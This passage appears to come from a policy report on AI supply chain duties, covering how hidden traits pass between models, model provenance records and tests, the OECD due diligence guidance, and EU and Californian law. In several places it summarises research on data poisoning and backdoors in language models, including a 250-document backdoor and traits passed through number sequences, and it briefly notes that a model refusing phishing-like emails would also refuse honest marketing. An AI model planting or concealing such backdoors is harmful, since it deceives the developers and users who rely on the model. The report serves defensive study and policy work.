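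Whether the effect depends on a shared base model determines which of a model's ancestors a company should worry about. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of the skill to Qwen students through unrelated answers, but a student built on Nemotron gained none of it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass preferences for three animals from Qwen to OLMo models and from OLMo to Qwen, and failed in both directions.

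Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base greatly helps a student model pick up its teacher's preference, but isn't necessary. They worked mostly with very small models, and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every student in a comparison group. When students trained on number sequences and shared the teacher's base, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, though some of this effect came from the probabilities of the animal names themselves.

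Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did see it with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often vanished when the model's standing instructions differed from those used in training. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original instructions and in 12.9% with no instructions.

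That makes hidden traits a less dependable way to corrupt a model, but it also makes them easier to miss, because a tester may use different instructions from the eventual user. Inspecting the model's parameters may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to a model. The method uses information computed from the base model, so an investigator needs to know which base model was used, and a record of the model's origin would provide that.

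### What happens when a developer removes the data

If hazards enter through data, a developer should be able to remove some of them by removing the data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

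The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. The rest presumably came from the new model being better at programming and at long tasks in general. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it may also have kept hacking knowledge from K3.

The model's records could mislead a customer into thinking that it was poor at cyberattacks because Moonshot had excluded cyberattack material. Testing is much more informative than records about an ability that a model shows whenever someone asks, but records become more useful when a flaw stays hidden until a trigger appears.

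### Four ways to trace a model

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, like the ingredients on a food label. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, which added fields for machine learning in 2023, and SPDX, whose version 3.0 has separate sections for AI models and datasets. A developer can fill in a bill by hand or use a tool such as the free generator from OWASP, a software-security foundation, which collects whatever is on the model's Hugging Face page. A bill proves only that somebody made the statements in it, and it can be valid even if it leaves out what matters most. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025), a paper about another generator, includes a bill for a real language model that gives its licence, task and architecture but has an empty list of datasets.

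Cryptographic signing protects a model file against undetected changes. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, which changes if anybody alters even one parameter, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then verify that the file is the one the key's owner signed. This check would reveal that an intruder had swapped the file on a hosting site, but not that the model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it. The user also has to trust that nobody stole the key.

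Some researchers want to apply signatures earlier, during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system that creates a signed bill of materials, including hashes of those materials, as the model trains. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, describe related designs that use secure hardware to certify the training settings and the dataset. If the training platform or the hardware is trustworthy, such a system could prove that a particular dataset went into a particular model, but the proof would not show whether someone had put 250 poisoned documents in that dataset.

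A developer who uploads an adapted model to Hugging Face can name the model it was based on, and readers can follow these links back through several generations. But the links are self-reported, so a developer who wants to hide an embarrassing base model can leave the field blank.

Statistical tests can check these declarations without the developer's help. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send the same prompts to a model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated models. If the model's outputs match the suspected parent's significantly more often than the unrelated models' outputs do, they conclude that it is a descendant. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of those the test flagged were descendants, and it flagged 80–90% of all the descendants. In a population with a smaller proportion of descendants, more of the flagged models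 would be false alarms.

Investigators can better determine whether two models are related if the parameters of both are public. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues calculate how likely the observed similarity between two models would be if they had started training from separate random values. They compared 210 pairs of open-weight models and identified every related pair.

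These tests need a suspected parent model to compare against, and the largest model in Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks had only 4 billion parameters. Because the tests look for inherited parameters, a model trained from random initial values on another model's outputs could pass as unrelated. Even a correct record of a model's ancestry doesn't show what data its ancestors were trained on.

### What the records contain today

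Erfan and colleagues ran the OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, all the ones with more than 100 downloads that they could process. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Every bill had the required fields, such as a serial number and a format version, but only 9.76% had anything about safety risks. Nearly all had a model description, but just 211 of these descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

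D'Avino and colleagues had earlier run ALOHA on a random sample of 312 popular models. Comparing the two studies suggests that some of the gaps come from the tools.

| Information in the bill | Erfan and colleagues | D'Avino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% | 91.03% |
| Datasets | 39.35% | 28.21% |
| Intended uses | 0% | 24.68% |
| Performance results | 0% | 13.14% |

One study found that about a quarter of popular models document their intended uses, while the other found that none of nearly 98,000 models do. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The OWASP generator probably missed this information. The figure for datasets is more credible, because both studies found datasets listed in well under half of the bills.

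*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites D'Avino and colleagues as tracing 99.18% of missing fields to information that the model card, the public description of a model, either omits or holds in a section the tool does not read. The original supports this figure, which combines two problems. Of the 1,470 missing fields, 77.62% were missing because the card did not contain the information and 21.56% because the tool looked in the wrong place. The remaining 0.82% were on cards with restricted access. Better software could find the misplaced information, but developers would have to add the information that the cards omit. These percentages apply only to the missing fields, which made up 39% of the fields that D'Avino and colleagues checked.

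Information that is absent from a model card may still be public. Xu and colleagues scored 26 code-writing models on how much evidence their developers disclosed about 20 ethical questions, such as consent, pay and emissions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the cards alone and 2.82 when they followed the references to papers and other documents. In one case, the OWASP generator found a model's technical paper but still listed the model's energy use as missing, although the figure was in the paper.

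Their results on training data are more relevant to safety. Six models trained to follow instructions declared some datasets, but five of them listed only the data from this later stage of training. By following the links to the base models, the researchers found declarations about the initial training data for four of those five. A bill that covers a model but not its base model can therefore look complete while leaving out most of the data the model learned from.

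*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few tools can produce AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) that comply with SPDX 3.0. *Are AIBOMs Welcome?* (Nocera, Romano and colleagues) found limited engagement with AIBOMs and mixed opinions about them in the Hugging Face community. Legal duties to document data and models could change developers' incentives, but they can't recover facts that nobody recorded at the time.

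### One company and its model's ancestors

Suppose a company selling bookkeeping software wants its own AI assistant. It downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and fine-tunes it on the company's help pages and conversations written by another model. How much could the company find out about each model the assistant was built from?

The company can learn the most about K3.1 Pro itself. If Moonshot publishes a hash, the company can confirm that it has the right file. It can also test the model on bookkeeping and check for itself whether the model is still good at cyberattacks. But it can't see which documents Moonshot removed, and it can't test for a trigger that it has no reason to suspect.

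The next ancestor is Kimi K3. Its parameters are public too, so the company could compare the two models and confirm that one descends from the other. But Moonshot did not disclose K3's training datasets at launch, so the company would know almost nothing about the data K3 was trained on. Following the documents would probably not help much. Xu and colleagues' sample included an earlier Kimi model, whose score stayed at 1.10 out of 5 however many references they followed.

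K3 may also have been trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of this, according to The Decoder. The company vetting K3 can't settle the matter, because Fable's parameters are private and comparing parameters would not detect this kind of learning anyway. If the accusation is true, the experiments with number sequences suggest that hidden traits would pass only weakly between models with different bases, but nobody has tested this on models close to that size.

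The synthetic conversations are the only input that the company fully controls. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so the company could choose a teacher model from an unrelated family to write them, although using K3.1 Pro or a close relative would be more convenient. It could also record which version of the teacher wrote each conversation. If somebody later discovers a backdoor in that teacher, the company can delete those conversations and fine-tune a fresh copy of K3.1 Pro without them. If the backdoor is in K3's training data, the company will have to wait for Moonshot to disclose it or start again with a different model.

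## The case for a general duty on AI companies to vet their suppliers

Duties on chipmakers and rules about model records each apply to one kind of input. Another view is that AI needs no special rules, because under general due diligence standards companies should already look for harm among the firms they buy from and sell to. Regulators would only have to explain how those standards apply to AI.

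A general duty to vet suppliers has some practical advantages. AI companies often play several roles at once, and a duty that falls on every company doesn't require sorting them into chipmakers, cloud providers and developers. Many large firms already employ people to vet suppliers. Lawmakers also don't have to predict which input will turn out to be dangerous. But a general duty may leave a company unsure what to ask its suppliers.

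### The OECD's guidance for AI

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026. According to an article on the OECD's AI policy site, all OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the text. The guidance is voluntary, but anyone can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end of each case.

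The guidance has six steps:

1. The company adopts a policy on responsible conduct, puts senior managers in charge and tells its suppliers and customers what it expects of them.
2. It identifies the harms it is or could be involved in, and ranks them by severity and likelihood.
3. It stops, prevents or reduces those harms.
4. It tracks whether its measures work.
5. It reports on what it has done.
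6. It helps to put right any harm that it caused or contributed to.

Most of this resembles the minerals guidance, except for the role of audits. Independent audits are a separate step for minerals, but for AI the OECD suggests outside audits as an option, for example when a company tracks its progress or remedies a harm.

The OECD divides companies by what they do, and a company can belong to more than one group. Its examples are most demanding for companies that develop and operate AI systems. These companies should keep a register of their systems, assess the risk of data poisoning, monitor any pre-trained models they build on and record where their data came from. A developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could consider training a smaller one. If severe harm is imminent, it should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

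Suppliers of inputs include investors and cloud providers as well as data vendors. They should find out which of their customers build AI, and what kind. If a customer's work looks high-risk, the supplier should ask which harms the customer has found, how it ranks them and what it is doing about them. Companies that merely use AI should ask the developer the same questions, and could test the product themselves. If the developer won't answer, suppliers and users can consult academic studies or safety ratings.

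A cloud provider that followed this advice would therefore ask customers how carefully they build AI, which American export rules do not require. The OECD's examples of high risk include uses that could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, so the answers could directly concern a model's dangerous abilities. But the examples are only illustrations, and a provider could follow the six steps without ever asking about weapons.

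How much a company should do also depends on its part in the harm. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a developer of software for detecting skin cancer buys labelled images from a firm whose workers report psychological harm from viewing graphic pictures. The developer did not cause this harm, but it is "directly linked" to it and should press the firm to improve. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to share responsibility. A cloud provider with a reckless customer would presumably be in a similar position.

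The OECD also borrows the idea of control points from minerals due diligence, and suggests semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (another name for base models) and very large online platforms. Concentration at these points makes it easier for a buyer to know whom to ask, but the OECD concedes that the buyer may find it difficult or impossible to leave such a supplier. A start-up that dislikes NVIDIA's answers, for example, has very little leverage over it.

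### Whether the guidance should name the risks

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, spent two years pressing for a stronger text. It welcomes the six steps but complains that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to people, workers and the environment. It also criticises the OECD for not addressing governments, particularly repressive ones, as users of AI. Trade unions made a similar complaint in TUAC's *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the unions wanted concrete recommendations on particular risks, such as violations of labour rights.

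The guidance lists high-risk uses ranging from weapons to hiring and describes harm to data workers, but it leaves each company to identify its own priorities. The OECD says it chose this "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen." It also planned an online tool for 2026, which it would update through consultation and new research, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP).

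The case for an adaptable text is fairly strong. When work on the guidance began, nobody had published the experiment in which one model passed a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers, so a fixed list of hazards written then would have left out this hazard.

But an adaptable text helps only if companies know what to look for. The OECD asks them to rank harms partly by likelihood. A company can use past reports to estimate how likely it is that the people who labelled its data were underpaid. It has almost no evidence for estimating the likelihood of a hidden backdoor in a base model, so it may rank the backdoor low. Severity could raise that rank, since the OECD considers how far a company can undo a harm, and nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. A separate list of known hazards, revised every year, would give companies a starting point while keeping the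 guidance itself adaptable. The online tool could serve this purpose if the OECD used it to explain technical hazards as well as to compare laws.

### Which AI companies the existing laws reach

Governments have turned parts of the OECD's general standards into binding law. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) analyses more than a dozen enacted and proposed supply chain laws to see whether they cover AI companies. It looks at harm done in making AI, such as damage from mining and data centres, and the experience of low-paid workers in Kenya who read violent text to help train ChatGPT. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes the same kinds of harm in Argentina and Madagascar, which supply minerals and data work to richer countries.

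Johnston judged the laws on how closely they follow the OECD's principles, how many AI companies they reach and how easily authorities can enforce them. The table gives the position at the time of the study.

| Law | Companies it covers | AI companies reached, according to Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, 2024 text | EU companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover; foreign companies with over €450 million in EU turnover | Microsoft and Alphabet, probably followed soon by OpenAI and Anthropic |
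| German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act | Companies with a head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there | Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Norwegian Transparency Act | Larger companies based in Norway, or selling there and liable to Norwegian tax | Google and Microsoft, but apparently not OpenAI or Anthropic |
| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act | Retailers and manufacturers with over $100 million in receipts | Google and Microsoft for their physical products, but not for AI services |

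The laws also differ in which inputs they cover. The EU directive refers to both goods and services, and to developing a service as well as extracting raw materials, so Johnston reads it as covering both the hardware and the software that go into AI. The American bans on imports made with forced labour apply only to physical goods, which would include a chip but not a labelled dataset.

A law can also reach an AI developer through its customers. The German insurer Allianz gives its employees a customised version of ChatGPT. If a court decided that Allianz needs this tool to provide its services, OpenAI would be part of Allianz's supply chain, and Allianz would have to vet it. This route could matter more than the thresholds, because large companies in every industry now buy AI. OpenAI would have to satisfy many customers, even in countries where it has few staff.

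Johnston nevertheless finds large gaps. The United States has no comprehensive law, and Asia has few if any. Rules based on employees or offices miss companies that serve a country over the internet. The laws do little about harm from the use of AI. It is also unclear who must report on shared inputs. If Microsoft owns a data centre and leases it to OpenAI, for example, the laws may not specify which company must report on the workers who made the data centre's chips.

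Johnston mainly proposes extending due diligence laws. American states such as California and Delaware could pass their own, and European countries could replace employee thresholds with ones based on a company's local business. Johnston suggests that revenue of $10 million or 100,000 users in a country would be enough to bring a company under the law. Meanwhile, Johnston says, AI companies should publish supplier codes, monitor compliance and let workers report abuses.

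### What changes when the aim is a safer model

Johnston acknowledges that better protection for workers could make models less safe. If a law led developers to stop using people to sort violent or abusive material, more of it could end up in AI products. A developer could avoid this by paying those workers properly and limiting their exposure.

The evidence is different too. Workers know when a supplier mistreats them, and a complaints line or an inspector's visit may reveal it. If somebody has poisoned a dataset, the supplier's staff may have no idea. The first people to notice may be users of the finished product, who have never heard of the supplier. The OECD's emphasis on consulting affected people makes sense for working conditions, but a company looking for a backdoor needs technical tests and records of where its data came from.

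Thresholds based on company size also suit labour protection better than model safety. A big company's purchasing decisions can affect thousands of workers, so it makes sense for a labour law to start with big companies. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and even a tiny supplier could let that many through. Large buyers under such a duty would catch that supplier only if they checked the data itself, and the duty would not protect small developers who bought the same data.

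Most of these laws require companies to check their suppliers, but a cloud provider concerned about model safety has to check its customers. The OECD guidance covers both suppliers and customers. A lawmaker who wanted to use general due diligence for model safety would need to cover both and add specific questions, such as which dangerous abilities the developer has tested for.

### What EU law now requires

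The European Union has three binding laws that already bear on AI suppliers, and each requires something different.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. The documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, where applicable, and how the developer selected it. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to provide the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

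In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list their main datasets, the most heavily used websites and any models on the market that generated synthetic training data. If the law applied to Kimi K3, a truthful summary could help settle whether Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The summary would be much less useful for finding poisoned documents, because large developers need to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A small site with 250 malicious pages could easily be missing.

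Article 53 puts the duty on the seller and does not require the buyer to read what it receives. The buyer has more duties if it uses the model in a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. Article 25 then requires a written agreement with suppliers on the information and technical access the buyer needs to comply. Article 15 requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, which is close to a duty to check a base model for backdoors. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

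A bookkeeping assistant would not normally be high-risk. Fine-tuning the base model wouldn't usually make the bookkeeping company a regulated model developer either, because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the compute used to train the original model. The company would receive information from its supplier but would have no specific duty under the Act to investigate that supplier.

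The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, places a duty on the buyer. From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components so that they do not compromise a product's security. A manufacturer might check whether the supplier issues regular security updates, search a database of known flaws, or run its own tests. It must also list the product's main software components. The due diligence duty also covers free, open-source components, whose authors may have no contract with the manufacturer.

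It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI models. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of model parameters consists of numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that the file is not a software component. The Act also covers products, such as an app that people install, but generally not a chatbot available only through a website. Even where the Act applies, it deals with security, so it would be relevant to a backdoor that let an attacker steal customers' records but not to a model that often gives bad tax advice.

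The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is the closest of the three to the OECD's general standard, and the EU has cut it back sharply since adopting it in 2024. In April 2025 it postponed the first deadlines. In February 2026 it narrowed the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. These companies will not have to comply until July 2029. They will also face limits on what they can ask of business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees, who probably include many data suppliers.

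This is the opposite of what Johnston wanted, which was lower thresholds. But the rules may still cover the biggest American developers. Johnston cites a projection that Anthropic's revenue could reach $34.5 billion in 2027, and the company would exceed the new revenue threshold if only about 5% of that came from the EU. European developers are more likely to be exempt, since few companies that specialise in AI have 5,000 employees.

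The directive would add little to model safety in any case. It covers harms to human rights and the environment from a company's own operations, its suppliers, and the distribution, transport and storage of its products, but not harms from people using those products.

| Text | Who must ask or tell whom | Subject | Does it concern the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidance (voluntary) | Suppliers and users should ask developers of high-risk AI | Harms found, priorities and safeguards | Yes, if the company treats it as a priority |
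| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must tell companies that build on the model | Abilities, limits and training data | Partly |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies providing the system must agree terms with their suppliers | Information and technical access needed to comply | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must check third-party components | Security flaws | Only if an attacker could exploit it |
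| Sustainability directive | Very large companies must vet their business partners | Human rights and environmental harm | No |

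## The case against: responsibility belongs with the developer

Supply chain duties make companies investigate one another. Sceptics would rather have a regulator deal with the company that trains the model, because that company chooses what goes into the model, tests it and decides when to release it. Most of these sceptics are writing about other issues, such as compute thresholds or misuse, and they disagree among themselves, but their reasoning also applies to duties on suppliers.

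### Clean inputs and dangerous models

Tin from a militia's mine is chemically the same as any other tin. Buying it does harm because the money goes to the militia, so a company that knows where its tin came from knows most of what matters. Knowing where an AI model's inputs came from is much less informative, because the danger depends mostly on how developers combine those inputs and train the model, and on what people do with it.

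The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view furthest in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would therefore have to refuse a lot of honest marketing too. Vetting the training data would not help, because a model only needs to write good emails to be misused this way. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

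*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that has a highly capable AI agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Either might be fairly safe alone, but together they could be very dangerous. Even a perfect record of what went into each model would not reveal the danger of combining them.

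Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar complaint about compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better with more time to think, so its abilities depend partly on the compute used to run it. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding, yet it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That was the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Even counting the operations is difficult, because it is unclear whether a developer should include the compute that generated its synthetic data or a training run that failed halfway. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could track the frontier through chips and energy only because larger training runs were the main source of new abilities.

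Supporters of supplier duties can answer that some dangers do come from an input. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments are the clearest case, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves list poisoned training data among the threats to widely used systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less to other failures. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the systems around it.

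The objection is also weaker against duties on cloud providers, which are meant to keep chips from reckless developers and don't depend on the chips being "clean". A limit on a customer's total computing capacity, like the one in the November export rule, avoids part of the problem with o1 because it counts the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

But the sceptics are right that clean inputs don't prove a model safe, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking skills showed.

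### How far a company can see

The company that needs to know about a dangerous input may be too far from it in the supply chain to find out. A company generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*.

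The companies involved in an AI service can also change from one moment to the next. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, a service that detects a face in a video passes it to a separate service that identifies the person, which may then trigger a third that raises an alert. If no face appears, the other two companies are never involved. An auditor visiting a smelter can review last year's suppliers, but the suppliers in this example may differ from one video to the next.

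Assessing a model's risks requires knowledge of both how it was built and how people will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both to do this reliably. The developer can't foresee all its customers' uses, while customers can't see how the model was trained, and small ones have to accept the developer's standard contract. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a more recent version of the problem, in which several companies in a chain can each give the same language model standing instructions, known as system prompts, but each company sees only its own.

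Some of this ignorance is a matter of habit. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many of them acknowledged possible harms but thought that preventing them was someone else's job:

- One person who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels.
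- An engineer who had built translation demos from existing parts took no full responsibility for the underlying software, because he had not written it. He expected the client who eventually deployed the system to deal with any bias.
- The technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers kept him away from users.

In Widder and Nafus's interviews, ethics paperwork often went to contractors. In one team, a contractor wrote the first model card. If this is common elsewhere, a law that demands more documents may get them from the people who know least about the model. We can't tell from the interviews how common it is, because Widder and Nafus recruited people partly through their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed them before ChatGPT came out.

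Due diligence was designed for companies that can see only part of their supply chain, though. A laptop maker can't see as far as the mine, so it asks about the smelter. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that know-your-customer checks, legal duties to disclose business arrangements and technical tracking of data could all help companies see further along the chain, although they expect customer checks to add only a step or two. Widder and Nafus want customers to ask suppliers routinely about their data and to put obligations in contracts. They also suggest that each company could add what it learns to a shared model card. Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, see governments as promising "choosy" customers, because the law can oblige them to ask. They also report other scholars' doubts that more documentation will change how suppliers behave.

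*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, which a legal duty could change. But other risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact, so no supplier can warn the developer about them. The developer may not know about them either, so suppliers' limited knowledge is a poor reason for making the developer responsible for everything.

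### One company to answer for the model

Suppose a data vendor, a cloud provider and a developer all carry out their required checks, and the model still causes a disaster. Each can document that it took reasonable steps. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers and lawyers call the problem of "many hands". *No One to Blame* (2026) includes gaps between organisations in a supply chain among the conditions that make AI unaccountable. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also give a technical reason. Different inputs can lead an AI system to the same output, so an investigator often can't trace a harmful answer back to the component that caused it.

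Regulating the developer avoids some of this by naming the responsible company in advance. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model above a high compute threshold. All such developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, follow and publish a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

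The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a major difference is that California makes developers publish their reports on their websites, while comparable disclosures in the EU go to regulators.

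Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and drop the compute threshold. In their example, the law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. It could then cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular model or its ingredients, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a secret training method. They estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to know well.

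This proposal is attractive, but the one company held responsible may not be able to prevent the harm on its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that responsibility should follow each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the problem. European data protection law already does something similar. Cobbe and colleagues describe how the EU's highest court has repeatedly held that several companies can be responsible for the same chain of data processing, typically each for the parts it influences. The companies may still struggle to agree who does what, particularly if they don't know about each other.

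Rules for one company also affect how hard the others try. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that invests in a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular market. Both can pay to improve the model's safety and performance, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

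A small example with invented numbers shows how the model works if we ignore performance. Every unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 10. A company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds, so five units cost 25 and six cost 36. With no rules, each company adds five units, because a sixth would cost another 11 and bring in only 10.

| Rule | Units the developer adds | Units the adapting company adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
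|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Adapting company must bring the product to 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Developer must add 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 66 | 105 |
| Developer must add 8, and the adapting company must bring the product to 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 96 | 96 |

The weak rule on the adapting company makes the product less safe than no rule. The developer knows that the adapting company must reach eight units anyway, so it stops investing, which loses it 20 in revenue but saves it 25 in costs. Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen across a broad class of cases, but never when the rule applies only to the developer. Well-chosen rules for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

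This result partly supports the sceptics, since a rule on the developer alone works better than a weak rule on the company that adapts its model. However, the developer is itself downstream of its data suppliers. If a supplier's income depended on the model's success, a weak rule on the developer could likewise lead the supplier to invest less in safety. A supplier paid a flat fee would have little reason to invest in safety anyway. All this is theory, and Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the theoretical model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

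California would find it hard to enforce its law against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. It could much more easily reach local companies that build on that developer's models.

### Who can afford the paperwork

A big company can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of sales, but a university laboratory that gives its model away has no sales and probably doesn't have one. Customer checks would be particularly awkward for an open-weight developer, because anybody can download the model and pass on a copy. If buyers have to vet their suppliers, the easiest choice is a large supplier with the documents ready, even if a small one is just as careful.

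*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* raises a similar concern about companies that adapt other people's models. These companies can weaken a model's safeguards, which is a reason to regulate them, but there are so many of them, and they vary so much, that direct rules might be impractical and discourage innovation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far paperwork can spread. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The employer would also have had to answer technical questions about a system another company built. They also worry that regulators, who have few technical experts, could waste time on trivial cases.

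Size thresholds are the obvious remedy. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that some of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and lawmakers could exempt small suppliers in the same way. Duties on foundries and major cloud providers would fall on some of the richest companies in the world. A size threshold works less well for data suppliers, since even a tiny one can do serious damage. One audit of each widely used dataset, shared by all its buyers, would cost much less than a separate investigation by each buyer, but someone would have to pay for it, and a free dataset brings in no revenue.

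### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Some of this dispute is about fairness, such as whether a chipmaker should answer for what its customers build. Much of the rest depends on five factual questions:

1. Can anyone check what suppliers say? Supporters expect audits and technical tests to catch false claims, while sceptics expect folders of unverified statements.
2. Does disclosure change what companies do? Developer laws such as SB 53 rely on it as well, so a negative answer would hurt both sides.
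3. Do companies improve risky suppliers, or simply leave them? The OECD's approach assumes that buyers will usually stay and use their influence.
4. Does the harm shrink, or does it move to companies and countries that the rules don't reach?
5. Is the improvement in safety worth the cost, including the cost to small developers and researchers who were never the main danger?

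## Whether anyone can check what suppliers say

Few buyers could investigate a data vendor or an AI developer themselves, so supply chain duties for AI would need to rely on checks by others, as the minerals industry does. To tell a laptop maker where its tantalum comes from, someone labels the ore near the mine, an auditor visits the smelter that buys it, and the laptop maker collects the findings. The industry has run such checks for about 15 years, and they still miss a great deal.

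### Tagging sacks and auditing smelters

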